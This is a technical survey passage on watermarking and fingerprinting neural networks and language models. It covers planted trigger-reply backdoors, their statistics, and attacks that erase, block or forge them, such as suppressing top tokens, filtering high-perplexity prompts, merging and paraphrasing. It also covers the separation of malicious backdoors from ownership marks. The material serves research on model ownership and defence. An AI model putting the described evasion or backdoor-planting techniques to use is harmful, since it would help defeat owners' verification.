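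Their own scheme has no such boundary. The owner collects pictures of many unrelated things, such as 250 from another dataset for a CIFAR-10 model, and gives them all one label to form a made-up class. Further training makes the average representation of this class resemble that of ordinary images, which helps copies of the model inherit the watermark. It also keeps the members of the class close together along the directions where copying is likely to scatter them.

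Removal often moves the made-up class to a new label without breaking it up, so the verifier counts answers on either the original label or the new one. On CIFAR-10, the mark lowered accuracy from 93.55 to 93.26 per cent. Models copied by two methods gave 94 and 88 per cent of their answers on those labels, and cleaning the copies with WRK reduced this to 79 and 75 per cent. Unmarked models scored 12 per cent. The lowest result in five tasks was 64.67 per cent, on a 20-class version of CIFAR-100. The verifier needs to fix the second label in advance, because choosing the most common answer afterwards would raise any model's score.

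The unrelated pictures used as triggers clearly do not overlap with ordinary data, and the thief's queries excluded their classes, yet the mark survived copying. Being out of distribution therefore does not by itself make a mark fragile. This mark is vulnerable to fine-pruning, however, after which Hu and colleagues detected it in 55 per cent of CIFAR-10 models and in none of the models for Caltech-101, a set of larger photographs.

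### Reading the runners-up

Hu and colleagues propose using the predicted label only for the task and reading the watermark from the other probabilities. Their scheme, TOPMark, uses the k most likely labels and their probabilities, which many services return.

The owner makes triggers by slightly altering ordinary training examples, for instance by rotating a picture or replacing words with synonyms, and assigns each trigger a secret bit. A hash of the owner's identity, the model's identity and a secret key divides the classes into two groups. To read a trigger's bit, the verifier ignores the main prediction, averages the remaining probabilities within each group, and takes the bit from the group with the higher average.

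Suppose a model returns dog 0.90, cat 0.05, horse 0.03 and deer 0.02, with cat and deer in group 0 and horse in group 1. Excluding dog, group 0 averages 0.035 and group 1 averages 0.03, so the bit is 0 because group 0 has the higher average. If the owner wants a 1, training can swap the probabilities of cat and horse, and the model still answers "dog". Each trigger carries at most one bit, which is less than a ten-class label could hold, but the model can encode that bit without giving a wrong answer.

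TOPMark lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points on six datasets of images, text and customer purchases. On the three image datasets, detection after attacks averaged 99.5 per cent. The next-best scheme, Bansal and colleagues' smoothed test, averaged 88.6 per cent and requires access to the model's weights. Neural Dehydration, which rebuilds trigger-like images from the model, did not reliably erase the mark. Detection was lowest, at 55 per cent, when a CIFAR-100 model was copied using only its predicted labels, but copying also cut accuracy from 75.6 to 52.5 per cent.

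The main tests assumed a service that returns every class's probability, and the verifier ignored the three highest. In a separate experiment, the verifier kept those three, and a list of only three labels worked almost as well as the full list.

But the thief runs the service under test and decides what it returns. Random noise added to the outputs hid the mark only when there was enough of it to seriously harm the service. More simply, the thief could return only the top label or make all the lower probabilities equal. Either would remove the evidence without changing any prediction, although customers who wanted the probabilities would notice. TOPMark therefore suits a dispute in which a court can demand full outputs, or a market in which customers expect them. The owner also needs a dated commitment to the triggers and their bits. The hash fixes only the groups, so without that commitment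 a false claimant could choose bits to fit someone else's model.

### Evidence outside the answer

Putting the watermark in a separate branch of the program also avoids the conflict. *Performance-lossless Black-box Model Watermarking* (2023) adapts Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor, in which a separate checker takes over when an input contains a valid signature. The paper replaces digital signatures with message authentication codes, which are faster to compute. The classifier does not change, so it loses no accuracy, but a thief who has the program can look for the extra branch and remove it.

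Shao, Li and colleagues, in *Explanation as a Watermark* (2025), hide the mark in how strongly the model relies on each part of a picture. The verifier divides a trigger image into as many parts as the mark has bits and submits copies with different parts blacked out. They record the probability of the correct class for each copy in a list v, and record in a table M which parts were visible. A standard regression then estimates the importance of each part:

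$$W = (M^{T}M + \lambda I)^{-1}M^{T}v,$$

where I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and λ is a small number that stabilises the result. A positive weight is read as 1 and a negative weight as 0. When the verifier hides one of many parts at a time, the sign depends on whether the probability ends up below or above roughly the average. If the average is 0.80, a part whose removal leaves 0.70 gives a 1, and one whose removal leaves 0.90 gives a 0.

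The owner trains the model so that these signs spell out the message while the trigger keeps its correct label. With an abstract image as the trigger, a 1,024-bit message lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 90.54 to 90.47 per cent, and the verifier read every bit correctly. More than 85 per cent of the bits survived 20 passes of fine-tuning, and more than 90 per cent survived the removal of 40 per cent of the neurons. These tests started from the stolen weights, so they don't show whether a distilled copy would carry the mark.

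Shao and colleagues put the chance of forging a k-bit mark at 1 in 2ᵏ, but this assumes the forger tries pictures at random. The extraction formula is differentiable, so a forger who has the weights could use gradient descent to adjust a picture until it produces the message they want. As with other marks, the owner has to register the trigger before the dispute.

The scheme can also work when the service returns only labels, but it needs more queries. The verifier then learns at most one bit from each masked copy, namely whether the model classified it correctly. With probabilities, 256 masked copies of an ImageNet picture were enough to read a 256-bit message perfectly. With labels alone, 1,024 copies recovered 73.4 per cent of the bits and 4,096 copies recovered 94.5 per cent. A thief who monitors the service could easily notice thousands of queries that all show the same picture with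 different pieces missing.

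## 2024 to 2026: trigger marks in language models and how they are erased

Because a language model can answer with any text, its owner can train it to give a strange reply to a secret prompt. An unmarked model would almost never give that reply, so even one match is strong evidence of copying, whereas a classifier's label carries only a few bits of evidence. Researchers usually call such a prompt and reply a fingerprint. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes fingerprints, which show whether one model derives from another, from watermarks in generated text, which show whether a passage came from a particular model.

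Many companies publish their language models' weights under licences that restrict how the weights can be used. Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them, merge them with another model's weights by averaging them, or quantise them, which means storing each number with fewer bits. The fingerprint has to survive all these changes.

An owner who obtains the suspect's weights could compare them directly with the original model's. *Instructional Fingerprinting* measured the average distance between the weights of Meta's LLaMA2 7B and those of 14 other models with the same architecture. Three unrelated models were 115 to 145 units away. Ten of the 11 derived models were closer, at 0.7 to 93 units, but the eleventh, a mathematics model called Llemma, was 189 units away. A small distance is therefore good evidence of copying, but a large one does not rule it out.

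### From secret prompt to verification

To make a fingerprint with this method, the owner prepares ten secret prompts. Each contains a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The reply to all ten prompts is the Japanese word for "hedgehog".

The owner adds 50 ordinary instructions with normal answers, so that the model does not learn to produce nonsense, and trains it on all 60 examples. Training a model with 13 billion parameters this way takes less than a minute on one graphics card. To check a suspect model, the owner submits the ten prompts and counts how often it answers "hedgehog".

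The simplest version did not last. When the researchers trained all the weights this way and then fine-tuned the models as a customer might, most models gave the reply to only 32 to 44 per cent of the prompts. Fingerprinting had also lowered their scores on standard tests. Part of the problem was that the training loss covered the prompt x as well as the reply y:

$$-\log p(x,y) = -\log p(x) - \log p(y \mid x).$$

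The first term on the right trains the model to predict random characters, which is useless for verification, so the researchers dropped it. They also placed the random characters inside a more natural request to decrypt a message. They fingerprinted four models and fine-tuned each on three datasets. Eleven of the 12 resulting models gave the secret reply every time, and the other gave it 75 per cent of the time.

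Some models also gave the reply to prompts that only resembled the secret ones. One fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model did so for 35.7 per cent of similar prompts, although most of the 12 models did so for few or none. A thief who knows the general format could therefore find the reply in such a model by trial and error.

Another version survived fine-tuning perfectly in all 11 models tested, but verifying it requires white-box access. The owner trains only the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, and a small extra component that stays private. To verify the mark, the owner puts the suspect model's embeddings and the private component into the original network. As with a latent watermark, the response appears only after the owner adds the secret part. The test examines only the suspect model's embeddings, which fine-tuning changes little, but a thief could focus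 on altering them.

### Binding each reply to its prompt

Someone could falsely claim to own a model by finding a prompt that already makes it say a chosen word such as "hedgehog". *CTCC* (2025) describes two methods, TRAP and ProFLingo, that optimise prompts to produce recognisable behaviour in a model without changing its weights. Their designers meant them for model owners, but a forger could use the same technique.

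Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, prevent the claimant from choosing the replies freely. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 possible replies, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". A hash function then assigns a reply to each question:

$$j_i = \mathrm{Hash}(q_i \,\|\, Q \,\|\, R) \bmod 256,$$

where q_i is the question, Q is the full set of questions, R is the list of replies and j_i is the position of the assigned reply in the list. Changing any question changes the assignment for all ten.

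The owner then trains the model to give these secret replies. A service operator can add standing instructions to every query, such as beginning each answer with "ANSWER:", which would make a check of the opening words fail. Russinovich and colleagues therefore train the model under many such instructions and with random tokens around the questions. Another term in the loss keeps the model's answers to other questions close to the original model's. In four models, the probability of the secret replies rose from almost zero to between 93.8 and 100 per cent. Heavy fine-tuning weakened the fingerprints but usually did not erase them.

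An owner needs only two matches out of ten. The researchers found that unmarked models gave an assigned reply less than once in 1,000 attempts. At a rate of one in 1,000, an unmarked model would pass about once in 22,000 tests.

This low threshold helps an honest owner whose mark is damaged, but it also helps a forger. A forger could start with nine questions that an unaltered model happens to answer with replies from the list. Rewording a tenth question changes all the hashes, which assigns new replies to the nine questions but leaves the model's answers to them unchanged. At least two of those answers will match the new replies about once in 1,900 rewordings, and a computer can try that many in a fraction of a second. Requiring all ten matches would raise the number of attempts to about 2⁸⁰.

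Russinovich and colleagues settle competing claims by checking for each party's fingerprint in the earliest public version of the model. This check does not detect the forgery, because the forged questions also work on that version. A judge could test the questions on unrelated models, or accept only questions that the claimant had published a dated commitment to before the model's release.

### How many pairs a model can hold

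Once an owner reveals a prompt to prove that a model is theirs, other thieves can block that prompt, so the owner may not be able to use it again. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, therefore looked for a way to store many more prompt-response pairs in a model.

Random strings are easy to add as triggers in large numbers because they are mostly unrelated to the model's ordinary tasks, but they are also easy to filter out. Natural questions are harder to filter out, but if their replies are random words, the model's performance drops noticeably after about 256 pairs, because it has to learn replies to which it assigns almost no probability.

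Nasery and colleagues choose replies that are unusual but plausible. The owner ranks the possible next tokens by probability and sets aside the most likely ones until their total reaches 80 per cent. The owner then picks one of the next three at random. For example, if the probabilities are 50, 20, 12, 5, 4 and 3 per cent, the first three add up to 82 per cent, so the owner picks one of the last three as the reply.

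They also limit the damage from training by mixing in ordinary text and pulling the weights three-quarters of the way back towards their original values after every step. The table gives the results for 1,024 pairs in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers measured the test scores before any further training, and the share of surviving pairs after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a common set of instructions:

| Replies to natural questions | Damage limits | Score on standard tests | Pairs that survived |
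|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Unusual but plausible | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Unusual but plausible | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

The model could hold 24,576 of the plausible pairs without a significant loss of performance. When the researchers added 8,192, more than 60 per cent survived fine-tuning, leaving the owner with at least 4,900.

Plausible replies are more likely to occur by chance, but the owner chooses among three tokens at random, so an unmarked model can be expected to match at most a third of the replies. If the owner tests 50 pairs and 38 match, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm to about one in 80 million. An owner with thousands of pairs has more than enough for this test.

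A large supply of fingerprints also lets an owner give every customer a differently marked copy, so that a leaked model can be traced to its source. Customers could prevent this by combining their copies and refusing to answer whenever the copies disagree. Nasery and colleagues therefore put each fingerprint into a random selection of copies. With 2,048 fingerprints and a 24.3 per cent chance of including each one, three colluding customers would share about 29. Their combined service would still respond to those 29, but an innocent customer's copy would contain only about seven of them. In simulations with 2,048 customers, this identified at least one member of the group almost every time. The method assumes that the group answers normally when its copies agree.

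### Further training and merging

The fine-tuning results above depend on the data the customer uses. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, fine-tuned fingerprinted models on French conversations. The success rate of Instructional Fingerprinting fell to zero in models with one and three billion parameters, and to 40 per cent in one with eight billion. In its designers' tests, which used other models and datasets, the fingerprint had survived fine-tuning almost perfectly.

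Merging weakens a mark more directly. Suppose fingerprinting adds a change d to a public model's weights θ, and someone else's fine-tuning adds a change e. The average of the two models is

$$\frac{(\theta+d)+(\theta+e)}{2} = \theta + \frac{d}{2} + \frac{e}{2}.$$

The change that carries the fingerprint is now half as large. The secret reply may still be the most likely one, but ordinary replies have a better chance of overtaking it.

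*VertMark* (Cheng, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested merging on medical, financial and legal text generators. Detection of PTLayer, a mark that adds layers tied to a private key, fell from at least 98 per cent to below 1 per cent in all three. But merging also ruined several of the models. The legal model with PTLayer saw its main test score fall from 91.67 to 21.25. The thief's best result was against BadEdit, a mark made by editing the weights directly. Detection of BadEdit in the legal model fell from 76.53 to 3.30 per cent, while the model's test score fell by little more than a point.

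### Blocking the reply

A thief who runs the model as a service can keep the secret reply from reaching the owner without removing the fingerprint from the weights. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten schemes against a thief who has the weights and knows how each scheme works, but has neither the owner's secrets nor another language model of equal quality.

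A language model chooses each token from candidates ranked by probability, and a fingerprinted model ranks the secret reply first when the prompt contains the trigger. The simplest attack removes the top few candidates for the first few tokens of every answer. If the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the candidates are "Paris", "paris" and "The", removing the first two makes the answer begin with "The". The customer may still learn that the capital is Paris, but a test that requires the answer to begin with "Paris" will fail. Against the strictest test, this attack hid every instructional fingerprint without reducing the model's usefulness.

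An owner can respond by accepting the secret reply anywhere in the answer. The thief then has to suppress more words, including variants of the reply, which makes ordinary answers worse. Training on a fixed reply makes the model overconfident about it, so the thief can limit the damage by suppressing words only where the model is unusually confident.

Strange prompts are even easier to block. The thief measures each prompt's perplexity, which is high when a model assigns the text low probability, and rejects the prompts that score highest. This works against random strings and prompts produced by optimisation.

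Nasery and colleagues blocked every fingerprint query for eight of the ten schemes, including Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash and the scalable fingerprints, with little loss of usefulness. They blocked 94 per cent for another scheme and 65 per cent for the last. In their abstract, they describe authentication as completely bypassed for all ten, but partial blocking may leave enough evidence to identify a model. If six of 100 secret replies get through, and an unmarked model gives each one once in 1,000 attempts, the probability of that many matches by chance is about one in 900 million.

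A thief may also be able to rewrite the answers with another model. Cheng and colleagues paraphrased answers with a general-purpose model of 14 billion parameters. Detection fell from at least 98 per cent to between 6 and 38 per cent for PTLayer, and to below 2 per cent for BadEdit. Nasery and colleagues excluded rewriting, arguing that a thief with an equally good model would not need to steal one. But a model that can paraphrase medical text may not be able to answer the medical questions, so the exclusion favours the owner.

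Designers have tried to make fingerprints less conspicuous. *CTCC* spreads the trigger over several turns of a conversation, so that no single message contains it. According to *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), a scheme called Implicit Fingerprint hides ownership information in a normal-looking reply. *EditMF* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) stores it as invented facts about authors, novels and their protagonists. Natural prompts get past a perplexity filter, but if the test looks for a fixed reply, an attacker can still suppress that reply. Nasery and colleagues blocked every query for Implicit Fingerprint and 94 per cent of those for EditMF.

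### A signal spread over a whole subject

Gloaguen and colleagues train a statistical signal, rather than a fixed reply, into the model's answers on one secret subject or in one language, such as French. They adapt a method for watermarking generated text. Before each new token, the method uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a "green" quarter and a "red" remainder. A teacher model favours green tokens when it writes French, and the owner trains the released model to imitate it. Training also suppresses the signal in other languages.

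To verify the mark, the owner asks many French questions and counts the green tokens:

$$z = \frac{N_G - \gamma L}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)L}},$$

where N_G is the number of green tokens, L the total number of tokens and γ the green share of the vocabulary, here 0.25. The owner claims the model if z exceeds 4, which an unmarked model would reach about three times in 100,000 tests. In a single answer of 200 tokens, this takes 75 green tokens, or 37.5 per cent. Over 10,000 tokens, 2,674 are enough, or less than 27 per cent.

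In all three models tested, the signal survived both fine-tuning on French conversations and paraphrasing of the answers. A thief who copies the model by querying it in French may also copy the signal, because ordinary French answers contain it.

But Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, found that the mark seriously damaged French writing. The recommended strength, δ = 4, multiplies the relative odds of every green token by e⁴, or about 55, which would raise green tokens' share of the probability from 25 to 95 per cent. On 500 creative-writing prompts, perplexity rose from 4.63 to 28.27, and an AI judge's average quality score fell from 7.76 to 3.73 out of ten. The original evaluation did not detect this because it relied on accuracy tests, where the score fell only from 0.64 to 0.61, and on a figure labelled perplexity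 that measured something else.

Halving δ still more than doubled perplexity, and at δ = 1 the signal was too weak to detect after some changes to the model. Hwang and colleagues instead favour a green token only if the original model already rates it almost as highly as its first choice. If "big" and "large" are nearly tied, choosing either does little harm. The teacher therefore boosts only the tokens

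$$S = \{v \in G : \ell(v^*) - \ell(v) < \tau\},$$

where G is the green list, ℓ(v) is the model's score for token v, v* is its first choice and τ is the largest gap allowed. This produces fewer altered tokens per answer, but the owner can combine up to 1,000 answers.

Two versions of this mark raised Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity by 2 and 4 per cent. Equally strong signals spread over randomly chosen green tokens raised it by 11 and 25 per cent, so the choice of tokens mattered as well as their number. The new mark remained detectable after quantisation, pruning, fine-tuning and changes to the service's settings.

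Those tests did not include a thief who tries to learn the signal. Nasery and colleagues had done this to an earlier domain-based mark, whose pattern leaked into answers on other subjects. They found which word sequences the model favoured and suppressed them, defeating 65 per cent of the checks. Even so, that mark was the most resistant of the ten schemes they tested. A sparser signal might be harder to learn, but it also gives the owner less evidence to begin with.

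### Marks in the chain of reasoning

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes within the Reasoning*, put the mark in the model's internal representation of those steps. They first identify the tokens that most affect the final answer, which in mathematics are mainly digits. Training then aligns the representations of these tokens with a secret direction v and keeps the others at right angles to it:

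$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[M_t\,\lVert \bar h_t - v\rVert^2 + (1-M_t)\,\langle \bar h_t, v\rangle^2\right],$$

where h̄_t is the representation of token t scaled to length 1, T is the number of tokens, and M_t is 1 for the important tokens and 0 for the rest. The first term is zero when the two directions coincide, and the second is zero when they are perpendicular.

These changes slightly alter the probabilities of the next token. The owner sends ordinary problems, reads the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and looks for the secret pattern. Because the problems are ordinary, a thief has no special prompt to filter. Before comparing, the verifier estimates how much fine-tuning has shifted the probabilities in general and subtracts that shift.

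With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the test detected the mark every time in four models. In Qwen2.5 7B, detection was at least 99.5 per cent after fine-tuning and 94.55 per cent after quantisation. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 73.20 to 72.37 per cent. Lu and colleagues also report 0 per cent detection for Instructional Fingerprinting before any attack. Its designers had found perfect or near-perfect recall, so the comparison probably did not test it as they intended.

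A thief can defeat the check by offering a service that returns only text. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover this case, or services that hide the reasoning. TOPMark has the same weakness because it relies on an image classifier's lower-ranked probabilities.

### VertMark: overwriting rare words

Cheng and colleagues' VertMark plants a trigger without training. The owner picks eight rare tokens and secretly makes each one a synonym for a common word in the model's field. Suppose the rare token is "CBC" and the common word is "patient". The owner replaces the embedding of "CBC" with a scaled and slightly disguised copy of the embedding of "patient":

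$$E'[\text{CBC}] = \frac{1}{1.5}\,E[\text{patient}] + \text{noise}.$$

A hash of the owner's identity and a private secret determines which rare tokens to use. The whole process takes about 11 seconds.

To verify the mark, the owner submits a sentence containing "patient" and the same sentence with "CBC" in its place. A marked model should answer both with the same meaning. The mark doesn't depend on a fixed reply that an attacker could suppress, and paraphrasing preserves meaning, so the rewriting attack reduced detection only from 85 to 83 per cent in the medical model and from 92 to 85 per cent in the legal one. In the financial model, detection fell from 91 to 63 per cent.

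Fine-tuning is unlikely to disturb the planted synonym, because a token's embedding receives no gradient from text that does not contain it. After merging, the detection rate in the three text generators was 55 to 79 per cent. Quantising the generators to four bits removed the mark completely, but also made them much worse or useless.

Unmarked models often pass individual checks, because changing one word does not always change an answer. Their pass rate reached 21.8 per cent in a medical task, compared with 93.3 per cent for the marked model. With 80 test sentences, that is about 17 passes against 75, still a clear difference. The owner has to measure the unmarked pass rate for each task, since a few matching answers do not prove that a model is marked.

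A thief who knows the method could attack the embeddings, so Cheng and colleagues tested two changes to the whole embedding layer. A linear transformation left most of the marks detectable. Resetting every embedding removed the marks but badly damaged the models. They argue that a thief cannot pick out the altered tokens, because plots show them mixed in with ordinary ones.

The noise may give the tokens away, however. It averages 0.1, not zero, so it raises the average of the numbers in an altered embedding by about 0.1. An embedding contains hundreds of numbers, so random variation in this average is small. A thief could calculate the average for every token, look for outliers and reset only those. If the specialised model began as a public one, the thief might also find the replacements by comparing the two models' embeddings. Either attack would leave most of the vocabulary untouched.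 An owner could counter the first attack, but not the second, by using noise that averages zero.

### Removing a backdoor but keeping the watermark

A company that downloads a marked model may want to remove malicious backdoors without destroying a legitimate ownership mark. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) report a procedure that does this. They train the model on additional science questions, then make it unlearn them, and find that this also disrupts existing backdoors.

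One version unlearns by gradient ascent, which changes the weights to raise the loss on the added questions. The other reverses the model's internal representation of those questions by minimising

$$1 - \cos(h, -h_0),$$

where h₀ is the representation at the start of unlearning and h is the current one. The loss falls from 2 to 0 as h turns to point the opposite way. During both versions, the model also trains on ordinary questions to preserve its abilities.

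These are the results for Mistral 7B:

| Method | Malicious triggers that still worked | Perplexity on simple stories | Watermark verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.60% | 5.73 | Yes |
| Merging with clean models | 20.23% | 15.12 | No |
| Locphylax (plants known triggers, then unlearns them) | 13.28% | 10.59 | Yes |
| BackFlush, gradient ascent | 1.36% | 10.52 | No |
| BackFlush, reversed representation | 0.98% | 6.39 | Yes |

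Rachapudi and colleagues describe the watermark only as a function that takes a model and a secret key and returns 1 or 0. They do not name the scheme, state how many matches it requires, or explain whether the verifier queries the model or reads its weights. They write that trigger-based ownership marks work in the same way as malicious backdoors, and their training loss does not distinguish the two. If the watermark was a secret prompt and reply, it is unclear why it survived when the other triggers did not. A different kind of mark could survive more easily.

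The yes-or-no result could also miss partial damage, since a model that had lost 70 of 100 secret replies might still pass a test with a low threshold. The experiment therefore does not show that BackFlush would preserve the fingerprints described above. The gradient-ascent version could also be used as a removal attack, because it erased the watermark without needing a clean model for comparison, although it nearly doubled perplexity.

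### Evidence in actual disputes

Public disputes over language models have so far relied on evidence other than trigger marks, or on evidence that may not have been planted. The accusation against Huawei's Pangu rested on a statistical correlation with Alibaba's model. In 2024, the developers of Llama3-V released it without properly crediting MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, the model it was derived from. They withdrew it after public scrutiny that used what Nasery and colleagues, in their study of attacks, call black-box fingerprinting. That term covers a model's natural quirks as well as planted responses, so the case is not evidence that a secret trigger works in practice.

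In 2024, an anonymous user published a model called miqu-1-70b, which turned out to be an internal model that a company had shared privately with early users. A different mark in each recipient's copy could have helped the company find out who leaked it.
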